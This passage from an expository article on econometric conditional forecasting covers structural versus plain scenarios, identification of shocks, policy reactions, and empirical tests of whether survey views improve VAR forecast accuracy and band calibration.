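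Their main example concerns the US federal funds rate at the end of 2019, when the Federal Reserve's target range was 1.5 to 1.75 percent. They ask what would happen to growth and inflation if the rate fell to 1 percent and stayed there for two years:

- As a plain view on the rate, this path lowers the forecasts for growth and inflation. Most past movements in the rate were responses to the economy, so a low rate is a sign of weakness.
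- If monetary policy shocks drive the path, there is a moderate boom, and inflation is slightly higher than in the unconditional forecast.
- If every shock except the policy shocks may drive the path, growth and inflation are lower than under the plain view, which attributes part of the low rate to policy shocks.

The difference matters when a central bank announces a path for interest rates, because the public may take the announcement as a forecast of a weak economy or as a promise of support. When the Federal Reserve's committee extended its guidance on low rates in September 2012, it meant the guidance as support for the recovery, according to its minutes.

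A scenario can also specify a goal and leave the policy path open. US core inflation had averaged 1.6 percent since the Federal Reserve announced its 2 percent target in 2012, a cumulative shortfall of about 4 percent. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues required average inflation over the next five years to make up the shortfall, and allowed only policy shocks to drive it. In the resulting forecast, the funds rate falls to about 1.3 percent and then climbs to 4 percent in 2023, while inflation peaks at 2.9 percent. Because of the late tightening, there is a probability of around 46 percent that output shrinks in the fourth and fifth years.

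Earlier methods set the other shocks to zero, which is different from keeping them at their usual distribution. In the two-shock example, suppose the demand shock must keep inflation at exactly 1 whatever the supply shock is. It then has to offset every supply shock, and the standard deviation of output rises to 1.17. With the supply shock set to zero, output would be 0.83 with no uncertainty.

The choice has a large effect on the interest rate scenario driven by policy shocks. In the unconditional forecast, growth one year ahead has a 5 percent chance of being below −1.2 percent. Fixing the path exactly and setting the other shocks to zero raises this threshold to +1.8 percent, which makes the policy look almost free of risk. Allowing for uncertainty about both the path and the other shocks lowers it to −2.0 percent. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues attribute the extra risk relative to the unconditional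 forecast to uncertainty about the causal effects of policy. The two-shock example shows that risk can also rise when those effects are known.

### What identification requires

A plain view on a series needs only the covariances of the forecast, which the modeller can estimate from past data. A structural scenario also needs the effect of each driving shock, and the covariances do not determine these effects. The following equations imply the same variances and covariance for inflation and output as the original example:

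inflation = first shock

output = −0.1 × first shock + 0.7 × second shock

An exact view of inflation at 1 again gives output of −0.10. But now the first shock alone would also give −0.10, and the second has no effect on inflation. If the model is linear and Gaussian, this pair of shocks and the original pair fit any data on inflation and output equally well.

Van Beek points out that for n series, the covariance matrix has n(n+1)/2 distinct entries, while the matrix of shock effects has n². The modeller has to supply the missing information from outside the data. One method is to order the series and assume that some shocks affect later series before earlier ones. Another is to assume that some shocks have no long-run effect on output. A third is to restrict only the signs of the effects.

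Sign restrictions are the easiest to defend, but they can leave a wide range of answers. Suppose we assume only that demand shocks move inflation and output in the same direction and supply shocks move them in opposite directions. In the example, the output that accompanies inflation of 1 could then be any positive number if a demand shock is the cause, and anything from −5.0 to −0.1 if a supply shock is.

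Antolin-Diaz and colleagues found a similar problem with monetary policy shocks, where sign restrictions alone often allowed implausibly large effects. They therefore limited the response of output and added historical evidence. For example, the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker tightened sharply in the last quarter of 1979, so they required that quarter's policy shock to be positive and to be the largest contributor to the quarter's surprise in the funds rate.

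For a scenario driven by policy shocks, the modeller only has to separate those shocks from the others, not identify every shock. The other shocks keep their usual distribution, so it makes no difference how the modeller divides them up.

### Reading causes from views on series

In both applications, van Beek draws conclusions about causes from views on series. The bond scenario is a reverse stress test, which starts from a financial loss and looks for the economic conditions most likely to accompany it. The forecast for a bond price of $85 shows higher interest rates, weaker industrial production, and inflation that rises steadily at first and falls as interest rates come down. Van Beek considers this pattern consistent with a cost-push shock, a rise in firms' costs that raises prices, and concludes that the investor is exposed to a cost-push scenario.

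The calculation does not establish this conclusion. The factor model's components are purely statistical, and it does not identify a cost-push shock. The two-shock example also combines higher inflation with lower output, although demand accounts for 36 percent of the inflation. The bond forecast could likewise combine several shocks that together look like a cost-push episode. To check, a modeller would have to identify the cost-push shock and calculate how much of the fall in the bond's price it explains.

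The recession scenario uses an equilibrium model in which the shocks do have economic meanings. Since either demand or supply could cause quarterly growth of −2 percent in five years' time, van Beek adds the view of zero inflation, which he says identifies the demand-driven case. The two-shock example shows how a second view can help:

| Views | Demand shock | Supply shock |
|---|---|---|
| Output −1 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
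| Output −1, inflation 0 | −1.14 | 0.86 |
| Output −1, inflation −1 | −1.86 | 0.14 |

Conditioning on the view about output alone attributes the recession equally to both shocks. Adding a view that inflation is average, which is 0 in the example, changes this only slightly. Demand becomes the main cause only when inflation is well below average.

Van Beek's view is that inflation itself will be zero, which is below the US average, so the view points towards demand shocks. But two numbers for one quarter cannot determine all the shocks over five years, and the forecast will usually still include some supply shocks. The smoother could give the expected size of each shock, which would show how much demand shocks dominate. A structural scenario would rule out a supply-driven recession directly by keeping the supply shocks at their usual distribution.

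### World growth and the generalised impulse response

Banbura and colleagues interpret their world-growth scenario more cautiously. They compare their forecasts with and without an extra 0.1 percentage points of world growth, and liken the difference to a generalised impulse response. An ordinary impulse response shows the effects of one structural shock while the others are zero. A generalised one starts from a surprise in one series and sets the surprises in the other series to the values they usually take alongside it. It therefore doesn't require identifying the structural shocks, but it doesn't isolate a cause.

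In the two-shock example, the generalised response of output to a one-unit surprise in inflation is −0.10, the same as the conditional forecast. Caspi and Ginker (2026) prove in the Bank of Israel discussion paper *What Drives the Scenario?* that the two always match when the only view concerns one series in the first forecast period.

The world-growth scenario thus shows what has usually followed unexpectedly strong world growth, whatever caused it. In the euro area, lending to households rises together with output, while lending to firms rises later. The narrow money supply falls for about a year, which Banbura and colleagues attribute to the rise in short-term interest rates. Their explanation is plausible, but it comes from economic theory, not from the conditioning. If a large US tax cut raised world growth by the same amount, the euro area might respond quite differently.

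The weights no longer match the generalised responses when there are views about several periods. In the three-step example, a view about T+1 alone changes the forecast for T+2 by 0.8 for each unit. If there is also a view about T+3, each view has a weight of 0.488 in that forecast. The weight on T+1 falls because the view about T+3 supplies some of the same information. Caspi and Ginker state that the weights on the first period then differ from the generalised responses at every horizon, which is slightly too strong because the weight of a viewed value on itself is always one.

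They use these weights to find out which parts of a scenario matter. The revision to any forecast is the weighted sum of the differences between the imposed values and their baselines. Their example uses a model of five US series and a scenario in which the spread between corporate and government interest rates widens by about two percentage points and the price of oil rises to about 60 percent above its baseline. Both paths run for 20 quarters, so there are 40 imposed values. Ten of them, all early values of the spread, explain about 94 percent of the variation in the revision to core inflation.

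Forecasters can use this result to decide which assumptions to check most carefully. It does not show that wider spreads lower inflation, since spreads also widen when investors expect a recession. Caspi and Ginker say they are not offering a structural interpretation, although they describe the spread as exerting "downward pressure" on inflation.

### Temperatures and greenhouse gases

A causal interpretation is harder to avoid when the view describes something that governments want to control. *Taking the Highway or the Green Road?* (Phella, Gabriel and Martins, 2025) forecasts global temperatures to 2050 with a vector autoregression of eight annual climate series that start in 1850. It conditions on high and low paths for carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide. The paper calls these paths emissions, but their units, parts per million and parts per billion, measure concentrations in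 the atmosphere.

With the high path, the forecast stays close to the unconditional one, and the temperature anomaly approaches 3°C by 2050. With the low path, the anomaly stays below 2°C, but the forecast becomes statistically different from the unconditional one only around 2047. Phella and colleagues interpret these results as the effects of climate policy. In another exercise, they start the low path in 2016 and conclude that earlier action would have stabilised temperatures about five years sooner.

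The model uses the past association between greenhouse gases and temperature, which also reflects the effect of temperature on the gases, since a warmer ocean absorbs less carbon dioxide. It therefore does not identify the effect of the gases on temperature. In the first years of the low path, the forecast temperature is higher than in the unconditional forecast. If this difference measured the effect of policy, it would imply that cutting greenhouse gases at first warms the planet. Phella and colleagues attribute the higher temperature to the sudden drop from the last observed concentrations to the first imposed ones, and advise readers to focus on the later years.

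The case for a causal interpretation is stronger for the later years, because physics provides independent evidence that these gases cause warming. That evidence supports the direction of the effect, but not the model's estimates of its size and timing. The estimated delay of more than 20 years before temperatures level off depends on the same associations that produced the forecast's initial warming.

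### When people react to the policy

Identifying the policy shock may still not be enough. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that people base their decisions on how they expect policy to be set, so a new policy can change the coefficients a forecaster estimated under the old one. In a Richmond Fed interview, Eric Leeper recalls that one reaction to this argument was "paralysis", the belief that vector autoregressions had no value for policy analysis.

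Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, propose a less drastic response. They separate a policy's direct effects, which occur while people's beliefs about the policy regime stay the same, from the effects of changes in those beliefs. A linear model captures only the direct effects. If these are within their normal range, people have little reason to conclude that the regime has changed, and the forecast should be reliable.

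In a simulated economy, money growth averages either 3 or 13 percent a year, and the public has to infer which regime is in force. Unexpected money growth of two thirds of a standard deviation every month for four years gradually convinces people that the regime has changed. By the end, the effect of their new beliefs on output cancels the direct effect. Unexpected growth of eight standard deviations a month for four months adds up to the same total, but people soon return to their old beliefs, and little of the effect on output remains after four years. A small, persistent change can therefore make a linear model's forecasts less accurate than a large, brief one does.

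Leeper and Zha's warning sign is the direct effect on each series divided by its usual standard deviation. Values near 2 or above suggest that the policy is not modest. In September 1990, the federal funds rate was 8.2 percent, and holding it there for four years would have given values of about 7 for output and unemployment and 4.5 for prices. Raising it to 8.7 percent in October and 8.95 percent for the next three months would have given values below 1.5 for all three. A modest policy can still make an important difference. The model put the probability of a recession in 1991 at 53 percent with this tightening, compared with 27 percent if the rate followed its actual path.

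The measure is not conclusive in either direction. When Leeper and Zha set the two regimes closer together to match US data, the persistent policy still gave a high value, but beliefs hardly changed. The measure can also understate how unusual the policy shocks are, because it compares a few months of them with the variation that four years of shocks would normally cause. The 1990 tightening required four monthly shocks of 2.3, 1.7, 1.0 and 0.9 standard deviations. The chi-squared test from the earlier section gives these shocks a p-value of 0.04.

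The same concern applies to conditional forecasts with no identified policy. Banbura and colleagues note that their world-growth scenario assumes shocks too small to change people's behaviour. The linear formula does not show where this assumption fails.

### When association is enough

Many users of conditional forecasts do not intend to change anything, and for them association is the right thing to measure. Suppose an investor trusts a market forecast that the federal funds rate will fall to 1 percent, but does not know why. The plain conditional forecast shows weaker growth, which is the right expectation because rates have usually fallen when the economy was weak. The scenario driven by policy shocks would wrongly predict a boom. If the investor then learns that the central bank is cutting rates for reasons unrelated to the economy, the scenario driven by policy shocks becomes the better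 forecast.

A bank that tests its loans against a recession does not cause the recession, and mainly needs to know which other losses tend to occur at the same time. But demand-driven and supply-driven recessions can have opposite effects on inflation and interest rates, and a view that doesn't specify the cause averages over them. A bank whose losses depend on interest rates should therefore run a separate scenario for each cause.

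## Do forecasts conditioned on views turn out more accurate?

A conditioned forecast can miss because the view was wrong or because the model produced a bad forecast from a correct view. Researchers can isolate the model's error by conditioning on what actually happened. To test whether real views improve accuracy, they have to use surveys and nowcasts as they stood on the date of each forecast.

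Even a perfect view can make other forecasts worse if the model's coefficients are wrong. In the three-step example, the model multiplies growth by 0.8 each period. If the true factor has fallen to zero and the forecaster learns the actual state at T+2, the conditioned forecast for T+3 is 0.8 times that state, with a mean squared error of 1.64. Ignoring the view and forecasting zero gives a mean squared error of 1. In this example, conditioning on the actual state improves the T+3 forecast only if the true factor is above 0.4.

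### Conditioning on what actually happened

Banbura and colleagues ran this kind of test on their 26 euro-area series. They used two VARs and a factor model to forecast 23 of the series for 1997 to 2012, given the actual paths of real output, consumer prices and the short-term interest rate over those years. The forecasts started from data for 1995 and 1996, and later values of the 23 series affected them only through the coefficients, which they estimated on data up to 2007. The forecasts for 2008 to 2012 are therefore the harder test, and they cover both the financial crisis and the sovereign debt crisis.

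Up to 2007, the forecasts stayed close to the outcomes for most series. The exceptions were wages, the GDP deflator (a broad price index), government consumption and the exchange rate, for which the bands were wide and their centres often far from the outcomes. After 2007, the forecasts were still close for most series but much too high for growth in money and credit. Banbura and colleagues call the forecasts for these years relatively accurate, with the possible exception of some types of loans and broad money. They conclude that a few common sources drive most of the euro-area economy, and that most of its economic relationships held through the crisis.

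Banbura and colleagues chart the forecasts against the outcomes but do not compare the errors with those of unconditional forecasts over the same years, so we can't tell how much the three known paths helped. The test is probably better at finding relationships that have changed, as with loans. Crump, Eusepi and colleagues (2021) use the same design for that purpose in *A Large Bayesian VAR of the United States Economy*. They estimate their model on data from before 2008 and condition on actual economic activity after the crisis to see whether inflation and asset prices behaved as before.

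*Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma* (Johnson, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much conditioning on future values improves the accuracy of forecasts of company accounts. Its neural network, Forma, forecasts 78 items in the accounts of American companies up to 20 quarters ahead. Forma is not a state-space model and does not use the conditioning formula. In half of the training examples, it received about 5 percent of the future values as inputs, and it learned from these examples how to adjust its forecasts of the rest.

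Forma then received each company's actual revenue for all 20 quarters. The mean absolute error on the other items fell about 6 percent, from 0.409 to 0.383 in standardised units. The forecasts explained 34.8 percent of the variation in changes, up from 30.5 percent. This gain was 0.9 percentage points one quarter ahead and 7.4 points after five years. It was 8.9 points for balance-sheet items, 5.6 for income-statement items, and 0.7 for cash-flow items, which are only weakly related to revenue.

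Johnson and colleagues call this an upper bound on the value of a revenue scenario, because a real analyst has to guess future revenue. The bound applies to views about revenue in this network, but correct views on several items might help more. The 6 percent gain is modest given that five years of revenue were known exactly, and some of it may be accounting arithmetic, since gross profit, for example, is revenue minus the cost of sales.

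### Nowcasts from a survey

Real views contain errors. Krueger, Clark and Ravazzolo (2014), in *Using Entropic Tilting to Combine BVAR Forecasts with External Nowcasts*, tested views about the current quarter. They forecast four American series in each of the 100 quarters from the third quarter of 1988 to the second quarter of 2013. Their model is a VAR whose shock variances change over time, so it is slightly more general than the linear Gaussian model.

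The forecasts were tilted to match the nowcast from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The view's mean was the median survey response, and its variance was the average squared error of the previous 20 nowcasts. The table shows the root mean squared error of the conditioned forecast divided by that of the unconditional one, so a ratio below 1 means that conditioning improved accuracy. Quarter 1 is the current quarter, and each row uses a view on that row's series alone.

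| Series | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unemployment | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Inflation | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

The gain for output growth disappears within a year, because growth in one quarter is a weak predictor of growth a year later. Unemployment and interest rates change slowly, so a better starting point improves their forecasts for longer. The gains for the bill rate are statistically significant at every horizon. Those for unemployment are large, but after the current quarter they are not significant at the 5 percent level.

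Much of the survey's advantage comes from newer data. The VAR used quarterly data up to the previous quarter, while survey respondents usually had labour-market figures for the first month of the current quarter. Krueger and colleagues also built nowcasting models that used data from the current quarter. These models had a typical error of 0.095 percentage points for current-quarter unemployment, compared with 0.151 for the survey and 0.235 for the VAR. The survey was better for output growth, with an error of 1.59 against 1.90, largely because respondents recognised the severity of the 2008 downturn sooner.

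Imposing a view that is less accurate than the model's own forecast makes the model's other forecasts worse. The model-based inflation nowcast had an error of 0.985, compared with 0.939 for the VAR. Imposing the nowcast's mean on the VAR raised the error for the next quarter from 0.997 to 1.024. Krueger and colleagues write that tilting improved forecasts two and three quarters ahead in all cases, but their results for this nowcast contradict that.

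### Views one and two years ahead

Ganics and Odendahl (2019), in *Bayesian VAR Forecasts, Survey Information and Structural Change in the Euro Area*, tested more distant views, using forecasts of output growth, inflation and unemployment one and two years ahead from 72 quarterly rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, from 1999 to 2016. Newer data explain less of the advantage here, because the VAR used data available at the survey's deadline and central bank staff nowcasts filled in the latest missing output figure. Most respondents also say they base forecasts at these horizons on judgement, or on a model they adjust by judgement.

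The fourth series in the VAR is Euribor, an interest rate at which banks lend to each other. The survey included no view on it, so the Euribor forecasts show whether conditioning on views about some variables also improves forecasts of others.

Ganics and Odendahl compared two ways of imposing the survey. Tilting gives the forecast the survey's mean and variance. Their "soft conditioning" keeps only the simulated paths that fall within 1.96 survey standard deviations of the survey mean at both horizons, so it is a range view. The table gives error ratios when all three views apply together, counting the survey quarter as quarter 1.

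| Series | Tilting, quarter 2 | Tilting, quarter 4 | Tilting, quarter 8 | Soft, quarter 2 | Soft, quarter 4 | Soft, quarter 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Inflation | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Unemployment | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Euribor (no view) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Tilting reduced the forecast errors for Euribor by about 15 percent, even though none of the views were about Euribor. Most of this reduction came from the inflation view, which alone reduced the errors by 12 to 16 percent from the third quarter onward. The output view alone reduced the unemployment errors by up to 8 percent.

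Spillovers can also make forecasts less accurate. The unemployment view alone made the forecast of output growth six quarters ahead 10 percent less accurate, although that result is only weakly significant. This is compatible with a theorem by Giacomini and Ragusa, which Ganics and Odendahl cite. The theorem states that, in large samples, imposing correct moments cannot worsen the average log score of the joint forecast of all the quantities, where the log score is the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome. The forecast of any one quantity can still get worse, and the survey's moments may not be correct.

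Comparing the two methods gives some evidence on whether to treat a survey as a noisy measurement or a final opinion. Soft conditioning, like a noisy view, moves the forecast only part of the way to the survey. It improved the unemployment and Euribor forecasts much less than tilting did, which suggests that the survey should have been given more weight. This doesn't show that the survey should be treated as a final opinion, because soft conditioning with a narrower range would also have moved the forecast further. Eight quarters ahead, the views made output growth forecasts worse, but soft conditioning worsened them less than tilting did.

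Much of the survey's value came from its response to a change in the economy. After the recession of 2008 and 2009, the VAR overpredicted quarterly output growth by about 0.3 percentage points on average. Tilting on the output views reduced this to between 0.05 and 0.12 points for the first seven quarters. It also reduced the average overprediction of Euribor eight quarters ahead from 0.76 points to 0.09. Before the recession, the VAR's output forecasts had almost no bias, and tilting on the output views made them slightly too high.

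Ganics and Odendahl tested whether a better model would remove the need for the survey. They tried a VAR with coefficients that drift over time, which had a smaller bias after the recession (between 0.14 and 0.25 points), and a VAR with 14 series instead of four. The survey improved most of the forecasts from both models.

### Long-run forecasts

Views about the distant future can also correct a VAR's long-horizon forecasts, which usually return to averages that depend heavily on the estimation sample. If the sample includes the high inflation of the 1970s, the model will forecast that inflation drifts back up.

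*Combining Survey Long-Run Forecasts and Nowcasts with BVAR Forecasts Using Relative Entropy* (Tallman and Zaman, 2018) compares a VAR tilted towards survey nowcasts with one tilted towards both the nowcasts and long-run survey forecasts, such as average inflation over ten years. From 1994 to 2006, adding the long-run forecasts cut the root mean squared error of five-year-ahead forecasts by about 32 percent for US inflation and 21 percent for the federal funds rate. It did not improve forecasts of output growth at that horizon.

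Estimating the VAR only on data from 1985 onward brought its long-run averages closer to the survey and made the gains smaller. With this VAR, the long-run forecasts reduced the error for inflation three years ahead by 8 percent over 1994 to 2016. They raised the error for unemployment six quarters ahead by 10 percent, though the increase was not statistically significant. So the benefit of these views depends a good deal on how outdated the model's averages are.

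A forecaster can also use the survey's long-run forecasts as the averages to which the model's series return. Tallman and Zaman found that this did about as well as tilting. Tilting was somewhat better for output growth over the first two years, and worse for the federal funds rate one year ahead.

### Are the bands the right width?

A 70 percent band should contain about 70 percent of outcomes. The next table gives the actual percentages for Krueger and colleagues' forecasts over the full sample, first with only the survey's mean imposed and then with both its mean and variance.

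| Series | Mean only, quarter 1 | Mean only, quarter 2 | Mean only, quarter 5 | Mean and variance, quarter 1 | Mean and variance, quarter 2 | Mean and variance, quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 87 | 70 | 66 | 71 | 68 | 66 |
| Unemployment | 86 | 82 | 65 | 75 | 71 | 60 |
| Inflation | 78 | 74 | 71 | 70 | 71 | 69 |
| Treasury bill rate | 96 | 81 | 49 | 81 | 73 | 44 |

With 100 quarters, these percentages would have a standard error of nearly 5 points even if the quarters were independent, so small departures from 70% mean little. Imposing only the mean leaves the current-quarter bands too wide, because they keep roughly the VAR's variance even though the nowcast is much more accurate. For the bill rate, the average band was 1.0 percentage point wide with the mean alone and 0.3 points when the variance was also imposed.

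Five quarters ahead, the bands for the bill rate are much too narrow even without the stated variance, and including it makes the problem slightly worse. Most of the shortfall probably comes from the VAR, which underestimates how far interest rates can move in a year.

Narrower bands are useful only if they don't miss too many outcomes. The continuous ranked probability score accounts for both the width of the bands and the misses. It is an average distance between the forecast distribution and the outcome, and it equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. For the bill rate in quarter 2, the score was 0.420 without a view, 0.337 with the survey's mean and 0.271 with its variance too. For output growth in the same quarter, adding the variance reduced the score only slightly, from 1.315 to 1.282.

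Ganics and Odendahl also found that the mean accounts for most of the improvement in this score. The variances mattered more for Euribor. With all three views, the score of the Euribor forecast eight quarters ahead was 9 percent better than the VAR's when they imposed only the means and 16 percent better when they added the variances.

By contrast, Andersson and colleagues found that bands are too narrow when a forecaster enters a survey's mean as an exact view. In the three-step example, suppose growth at T+2 really has mean 2 and variance 0.82, but the forecaster fixes it at 2. The 70 percent band then contains the outcome 63 percent of the time at T+1 and 60 percent of the time at T+3.

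At the end of 2008, the survey's nowcasts were so far from the VAR's forecasts that few simulated paths came close to them. When Krueger and colleagues imposed the means and variances for all four series together, ten of the 5,000 simulated paths got 55 percent of the total weight. Sampling more paths from the tails spread the weights more evenly but did not make the forecasts more accurate. Over the whole sample, imposing the four views together did about as well as imposing them one series at a time.

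### Why a stress scenario has no score

Chan and colleagues imitated the Federal Reserve's 2020 stress test by forecasting how the other 28 series in their model would probably move if inflation, unemployment and the ten-year interest rate followed the prescribed paths. We can't use the outcomes for the other series to judge whether the forecast was right unless all three actually follow those paths.

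In the earlier example, inflation equals half of underlying growth plus an independent error, so a scenario with growth of −4 gives an inflation forecast of −2. If growth turns out to be 0 and inflation 0.1, the forecast misses by 2.1, almost entirely because the scenario did not happen. Conditioning on the actual growth of 0 instead gives an inflation forecast of 0 and an error of 0.1. This is a fair test of the model in an ordinary year, but it provides no evidence on whether inflation would fall to −2 in a deep recession, when the relationship might be different.

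For the same reason, Crump and colleagues offer only limited reassurance when they find that their model of 31 American series forecasts about as well in real time as professional forecasters and the Federal Reserve's staff.

Scenarios about policies are even harder to check. Crump and colleagues conditioned on the path of tax revenue after the American tax cuts of 2017, and their forecast of output after three years was more than 1 percent higher than the unconditional forecast. Nobody observed the same economy without the tax cuts, so comparing actual output with the conditional forecast would mix the effect of the cuts with everything else that happened in those three years.

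Forecasters can come closest to scoring a stress scenario by testing their model on a past crisis. They estimate the model on data from before the crisis, condition on the paths that some series actually took, and compare the forecasts for the other series with what happened. Banbura and colleagues did this for 2008 to 2012. Their models forecast most series well but missed some, including loans, which matter a great deal in a bank's stress test.
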